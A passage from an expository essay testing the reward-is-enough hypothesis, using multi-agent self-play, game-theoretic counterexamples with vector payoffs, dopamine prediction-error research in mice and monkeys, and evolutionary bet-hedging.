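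A second learner may not be necessary. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) keeps the model that generates problems fixed and selects problems that are hard for the current solver. A rule for choosing training data replaces the challenger's reward, and only the solver learns.

### Games with nothing to maximise

In R-Zero, the Solver's progress lowers the Challenger's reward. Suppose half of the Solver's answers to a question agree, and ignore the penalty for repetition. The Challenger earns 1 and the Solver earns 0.5 on average. Once the Solver has learned to give the same answer 80% of the time, the Challenger earns 0.4 and the Solver 0.8. The Solver's own reward has risen, but the total has fallen from 1.5 to 1.2, so the two models can't be jointly maximising the total.

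The same thing happened in practice in *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026), where the proposer's reward rose and then declined as the solver improved. The paper warns against reading this decline as worse performance or comparing the two roles' rewards directly.

In some games, there can be no single quantity that all the agents are maximising. Suppose a thief visits the site that the robot patrols. Each night, the robot guards either the gate or the store, and the thief tries one of them. The robot earns 1 if they choose the same place, and the thief earns 1 if they don't. If both choose the gate, the thief does better by switching to the store. The robot then gains by following, the thief by going back to the gate, and the robot by following again, which returns them to where they started. Each switch raises the reward of whoever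 makes it, so a quantity that both were maximising would have to rise four times and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

This game does have an equilibrium, in which both toss a coin every night and neither can gain by changing only its own policy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, as long as the players may choose at random and each payoff is a single number.

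Vamplew and colleagues point out that this guarantee can fail when payoffs are lists of numbers, even if everyone knows how each player values those lists. Suppose the robot's owner records how often it catches the thief at the gate and how often at the store, and cares only about the higher of the two averages. If the thief chooses between them by tossing a coin, a robot that always guards the gate catches it there on half of the nights and scores 0.5, while a robot that also tosses a coin catches it on a quarter of the nights at each place and scores 0.25. Whatever the thief does, the robot's best policy is to stay in one place. But the thief then goes to the other place, and the robot does better by moving there, so no pair of policies is an equilibrium.

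Nash's proof relies on a random mixture of two best replies also being a best reply. That is true when each player maximises the average of a single number, but it isn't true for this robot, because the owner applies the rule to averages. If the owner applied it to each night separately, the robot would score 1 whenever it caught the thief, and the original equilibrium would return. The example of the hospital with two floors also depended on whether the rewards were combined before or after averaging.

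A weighted sum turns a list of payoffs back into a single number, which restores Nash's guarantee, but it doesn't help in every type of game. Vamplew and colleagues cite work showing that when agents form coalitions, there may be no stable way to divide them into groups, even if every agent values its payoffs by a known weighted sum.

### Other agents as part of the environment

According to Vamplew and colleagues, Silver and his co-authors respond to cases with many agents by arguing that social intelligence can emerge when an agent simply treats the other agents as part of its environment and maximises its own reward.

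For one agent, this is a good answer. If the thief's policy is fixed, the robot faces an ordinary task with a scalar reward. If the thief learns, the state can in principle include everything the thief has learned, although the robot can't observe it. Vamplew and colleagues object that a competing agent has to weigh its main goal against how its actions affect its opponents' later choices. But those choices matter to the agent only through its own future reward, so a single return already covers them. Their point about cooperation is stronger. Partners with different needs have to find a compromise they all accept, and no single partner's reward determines what that compromise should be.

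The reply also leaves open how the whole system will behave. Each agent's reward explains why that agent changes its policy, but not whether the policies ever stop changing, which equilibrium the agents reach if there are several, or whether the result will be any good. The rewards in R-Zero had the same form in the fourth round as in the first, yet the Solver got better and then worse.

The agents' rewards may not reflect even steady progress. In Capture the Flag, one team's win is the other's loss, so the average win rate across the population stays at one half however skilled the agents become. Jaderberg and colleagues measured progress by having agents from different stages of training play against one another, against scripted programs and against people. Their goal, a population of strong players, can be measured by a scalar, such as the win rate against a fixed set of opponents, but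 no agent received that scalar as its reward.

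## Reward signals in the brain

The reward-is-enough hypothesis covers natural as well as artificial intelligence, so evidence from animals can test it. Because nobody wrote down an animal's rewards, researchers have to infer them from its behaviour, body and brain. Much of the evidence comes from neurons that release dopamine.

### The classical account

According to the classical account, dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard way to learn a value function, calculates such an error at every step:

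δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the estimated value of the previous state and V(s′) is the estimated value of the new one. The learner raises V(s) when δ is positive and lowers it when δ is negative.

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment and a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1 a second later. With γ = 0.9 per second, the errors are:

| Event | Before learning | After learning |
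|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | 0.9 |
| Juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | −1 |

Dopamine neurons respond much like a reward prediction error. They fire more than usual after an unexpected reward, at their normal rate after a fully expected one, and less when an expected reward does not arrive. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) reports that, in a task with several steps, the responses of monkeys' dopamine neurons closely matched the prediction error for the sum of several future rewards. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) adds that the errors concern subjective value, and that monkeys and rodents repeat actions that excite these neurons.

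Recent work on mice shows how the brain could calculate the error. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) locates the calculation in a loop between dopamine neurons and D1 neurons. The D1 neurons are in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine and helps to select actions. Mesa (2026) reports in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that the researchers paired a smell with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres instead of water, and the D1 neurons came to respond more to the smell. When the researchers stimulated the D1 neurons, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then fell quiet. This delayed inhibition in effect subtracts the previous value from the current one, and the relative sizes of the burst and the inhibition set the discount factor γ.

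The circuit responded this way even in untrained mice, which is good evidence that dopamine neurons compute something close to δ. This result doesn't rule out a rival theory, ANCCR, in which dopamine signals whether one event caused another. ANCCR also involves a difference between current and previous values, as its author, Vijay Namboodiri, told Mesa.

However, an animal with many kinds of prediction error doesn't necessarily have many goals, because a prediction error isn't a reward. Each learner in Horde also had its own error. For each new finding about dopamine, it matters whether the neurons differ in what they predict, how they predict it, or which outcomes count as good.

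### Neurons with different time horizons

Two studies that *Nature* published together in 2025 found that dopamine neurons differ in how steeply they discount future reward. Paul Masset, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks. Harvard MCB's *Understanding Dopamine Neurons on Multiple Timescales* explains that each neuron had a fixed discount rate, but the rate varied between neurons. Researchers had taken this variation for noise.

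The other study shows what this variety makes possible. In the table, one neuron has a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 per second and another has 0.5.

| A cue predicts | Value for γ = 0.9 | Value for γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A reward of 1 after one second | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A reward of 1.52 after five seconds | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The first neuron alone can't distinguish a small, early reward from a larger, later one, but the two neurons together can.

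Neurons also differ in how strongly they weigh positive and negative prediction errors, which occur when a reward is better or worse than expected. If a cue precedes a reward of 0 or 10 equally often, a learner that weighs both kinds of error equally settles on a value of 5. One that gives positive errors four times the weight of negative ones settles on 8, because 4 × (10 − 8) equals 8 − 0, and one that does the reverse settles on 2. All three would settle on 5 if the reward were always 5, so the spread of their values reflects how much the reward varies.

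*Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Sousa, 2024) describes a search for both kinds of variety in mice. The mice smelled odours that predicted water after different delays, or varying amounts of water after three seconds. From 450 milliseconds of the neurons' responses to an odour, the researchers could reconstruct a map of how likely each amount of reward was at each delay. The decoded reward times correlated with when the mice began to lick. When the researchers removed the shortest or longest delay, the neurons' discount factors shifted to suit the new range.

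The supplement to *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025) lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice, with at most six from any one session. The researchers therefore had to build the map by combining neurons recorded at different times and in different animals. The map shows that information about future reward is available across such neurons, but not that a mouse's brain uses it as a map.

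If a mouse can read the map, it would be useful when the animal's needs change. Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) describes simulations in which artificial agents with the map's information made better choices when rewards changed over time or depended on hunger. Without relearning the map, an agent can give more weight to small, early rewards when it is hungry and wait for a larger reward when it is sated.

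Time horizons also vary between brain regions. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) found the longest horizons in the ventral (lower) striatum and the shortest in the dorsolateral (upper outer) part. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* gives examples from monkeys. A neuron deep in the midbrain had a discount factor of 0.66, while a shallower one had a factor of 0, so its activity followed only the immediate reward. But Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, suggest that regional differences could instead arise because learned values fade faster in some regions than in others.

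None of this requires more than one kind of reward. The mice in the map study worked for water throughout, and their neurons carried different predictions about it. But *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) shows that many learners with different fixed discount rates together produce hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over longer ones. An animal that acts on their combined predictions can reverse its preferences as a reward comes closer, like the person who kept postponing work. No Markov reward on the original states represents such preferences.

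### Errors about actions and neutral events

Some dopamine signals don't seem to concern reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another. Dopamine release tracked errors in these predictions, and later also errors in predicting reward.

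The third *Nature* study of 2025 found a dopamine signal for errors in predicting the animal's own actions. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right for a reward depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. They measured dopamine in the ventral striatum in seven mice, and in the tail of the striatum, towards the back of the brain, in ten.

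In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed the classical account. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when a mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain, but did not respond significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. The response to turning shrank as the mouse learned which way it would turn after each sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same turn again produced a larger response.

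One would expect this from an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action. If a mouse turns left after low tones 90% of the time, a left turn after a low tone gives an error of about 0.1. After an unfamiliar sound, when left and right are equally likely, the error is 0.5.

To test whether the signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choice. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose the side opposite the stimulated half of the brain. Stimulating the ventral striatum at the same moment had no such effect. The mice also did not seek out or avoid a place where they received stimulation in the tail of the striatum, so the stimulation made them repeat an action without working as an ordinary reward or punishment.

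A learner that only repeats its past actions can't find out which actions earn reward. In the researchers' simulations, a controller trained on action errors alone kept choosing at random. One trained on reward errors learned the task, and the two together learned it faster. The experiments in mice fit these results. Destroying the tail in 11 mice slowed their learning and lowered their best performance, compared with ten control mice. Temporarily silencing neurons there had no significant effect early in training, but had a consistent one once mice chose correctly more than 65% of the time.

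The mouse learns what to do from reward, and the second signal, the action error, helps turn that behaviour into a habit. This is strong evidence against the view that dopamine carries only one kind of error, but weak evidence against the expressibility claim, because the action error doesn't specify anything for the mouse to achieve. A habit can outlast the reward that created it, and the animal's behaviour then no longer shows what it currently wants. Greenstreet and colleagues cite associations that monkeys retained for more than 100 days without reinforcement.

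### Separate values for food and drink

Evidence for separate rewards would have to show that dopamine neurons respond differently to food and drink that an animal likes equally well. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for this difference in data from an earlier experiment on a monkey. Five pictures predicted different amounts of juice or banana. The original experimenters used the monkey's choices between the pictures to estimate the subjective value of each reward, then recorded 19 dopamine neurons while showing the monkey one picture at a time.

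The largest amounts of juice and banana were the monkey's two favourite rewards. Across neurons, the correlation between the responses to these two rewards was slightly negative. It should have been positive if every neuron carried the same error. All 19 neurons responded more to rewards of higher value, but in seven of them the strength of this effect depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. When Millidge and colleagues shuffled the reward types 1,000 times, they never found as many as seven such neurons.

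Most of the neurons carried a mixture of the food and drink errors, rather than dividing neatly into a group for each. Millidge and colleagues call their test preliminary because it rests on a few neurons from one animal.

They explain such neurons with a model in which an animal learns a separate value function Vᵢ for each type of reward, using a separate prediction error. It then combines the values according to its current needs:

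V(s) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s)

where mᵢ is the strength of the need for reward i. An experiment on rats shows why this could help. The rats learned that one lever went with sugary juice and another with unpleasantly salty water. When researchers put them in a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, they went straight to the salt lever.

Ordinary TD learning can't explain this, because its stored value for the salt lever stays low until the rat tastes salt in the new state. In the reward bases model, only the weights have to change. Suppose each lever has a value of 1 for its own substance and 0 for the other. With weights of 1 for sugar and −1 for salt, the rat prefers the sugar lever. If the weight for salt rises to 3, it prefers the salt lever at once.

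Millidge and colleagues also simulated an agent that wandered at random for 1,000 steps around a grid of 36 squares with three objects. Each object had its own reward signal, which gave the agent 5 for reaching that object and −0.1 on all other squares. With equal weights for the three signals, the agent's combined values matched those of an ordinary TD learner. The agent could then switch immediately to weights of 1, ½ and 0, whereas the TD learner would have had to learn again.

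A successor representation, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each square from each starting square, allows a similar switch. The new model performed about as well in the researchers' tests and used much less memory. On this grid, a successor representation needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, while three value functions need 3 × 36 = 108.

Millidge and colleagues overstate their agent's advantage when they say it instantly obtains the optimal values for new needs. The separate values it learns are for the policy it followed while learning. When the weights change, the newly weighted sum of those values is still correct for that policy, but another policy may now be better. The Ms. Pac-Man program had the same problem with its separate estimates.

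The model also weights future rewards by the animal's present needs. Suppose a mouse isn't thirsty now but will be in an hour, and one of two paths leads past the only stream. The weight on water is currently 0, so the stream has no value in the model and the mouse has no reason to take that path. An agent that maximised a single reward, with thirst included in the state, would learn to plan for later thirst.

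Needs also affect learning. In one experiment, fish that first encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it more often than an equally good alternative they had encountered while full. Millidge and colleagues, who cite the experiment, can account for this by multiplying each prediction error by the corresponding need, so that a hungry animal learns faster about food.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Having Multiple Selves Helps Learning Agents Explore and Adapt in Complex Changing Worlds*, simulated agents that had to keep several bodily quantities near healthy levels. They compared agents that had a separate learner for each need with agents that had a single learner and one overall measure of success. The agents with separate learners explored more without any added incentive, coped better when the environment changed, and balanced their needs better as the number of needs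 grew.

This result favours designs with separate learners. But the single learner's measure already covered all the needs, so one number was enough to specify the task. As with the fruit-collecting agents, splitting the reward helped with learning.

### Whether an animal has one goal

Vamplew and colleagues argue that an animal has no single primary objective. Evolution favours reproduction, but an animal needn't represent reproduction as a goal. It seeks food, water, sex and company, and reproduces as a result. Even one nutrient can involve several signals. Salt, for example, acts on taste receptors, on sensors that respond to swallowing and digestion, and on sensors that detect how concentrated the blood is.

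They add that pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and conclude that one reward signal could not combine the two. But a single reward could combine them by subtracting 10 for each second of injury and 0.001 for each second without food, with the hunger penalty rising as the animal starves. The animal would then deal with the injury first. Different urgency is a problem for a Markov reward only if it reflects different discount factors.

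Vamplew and colleagues also don't accept dopamine as the single objective, because it signals errors in predicting reward, not reward itself. They are right, and the newer evidence for several kinds of error strengthens their case. But the expressibility claim requires only that some scalar reward rank the animal's options as the animal does, even if no chemical or region in the brain carries the total reward.

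One reply is that the brain converts different goods into a common currency. The monkey that chose between juice and banana ranked them on one scale, and brain imaging and recordings suggest that part of the prefrontal cortex represents such a scale. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* adds evidence from the amygdala, based on recordings of 156 neurons in two monkeys that saw cues for the size or probability of a reward. But continuity is only one of the five axioms, and the experiment did not test whether an animal puts safety before any amount of food.

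Vamplew and colleagues accept that there may be a common currency but point out that the relative values of different rewards change. Food is worth more to a hungry animal, and water to a thirsty one. A scale that holds at one moment is therefore not enough to support the expressibility claim.

The second reply deals with this by including the body in the state. If b stands for the animal's hunger, thirst and salt level, the reward is

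r(s, b) = Σ mᵢ(b)rᵢ(s)

This is an ordinary Markov reward, like that of a parcel robot that values parcels less when its battery is low. The reply successfully defends the expressibility claim against the objection that an animal's needs change. It requires only a modest assumption, because an animal's bodily state does reflect how long it has gone without food or water.

The reply would be empty if a researcher could invent a new bodily state to explain every choice. The salt experiment avoids this because the researchers changed the rats' bodies first and then observed what the rats did. But the reply can't repair a preference that violates independence, and it doesn't help if some values can't be compared at all. Vamplew and colleagues cite research on ten basic human values, including security and autonomy, and we can't tell how someone ranks those two from how hungry they are.

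The third reply is that evolution provides a single outer objective. Schultz writes that survival and selection require organisms to maximise reward, and one might say that hunger and thirst are only means to reproductive success, much as the evolved rewards in Capture the Flag were means to winning. But this reply applies the expressibility claim to the process that produced the animal's goals, not to the goals themselves. An animal that eats because it is hungry has a goal whether or not eating helps it to reproduce.

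Even the outer objective does not have to give each organism a scalar reward. For example, suppose a plant's seeds can sprout or stay dormant, and wet and dry years are equally common but unpredictable. A seed that sprouts produces four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dormant seed survives either way.

| Strategy | Average seeds per year | Growth over one wet and one dry year |
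|---|---|---|
| Always sprout | 2 | 4 × 0 = 0 |
| Always stay dormant | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Sprout half of the time | 1.5 | 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 |

In a large population, selection favours the third strategy, although each of its seeds behaves like a seed from one of the other two strategies, chosen at random. As with the robot that tossed a coin to choose a hospital floor, no scalar reward given to individual seeds could rank this strategy above both of the others. The long-run growth rate is still a single number that describes what selection favours here, but it measures the whole lineage of plants.
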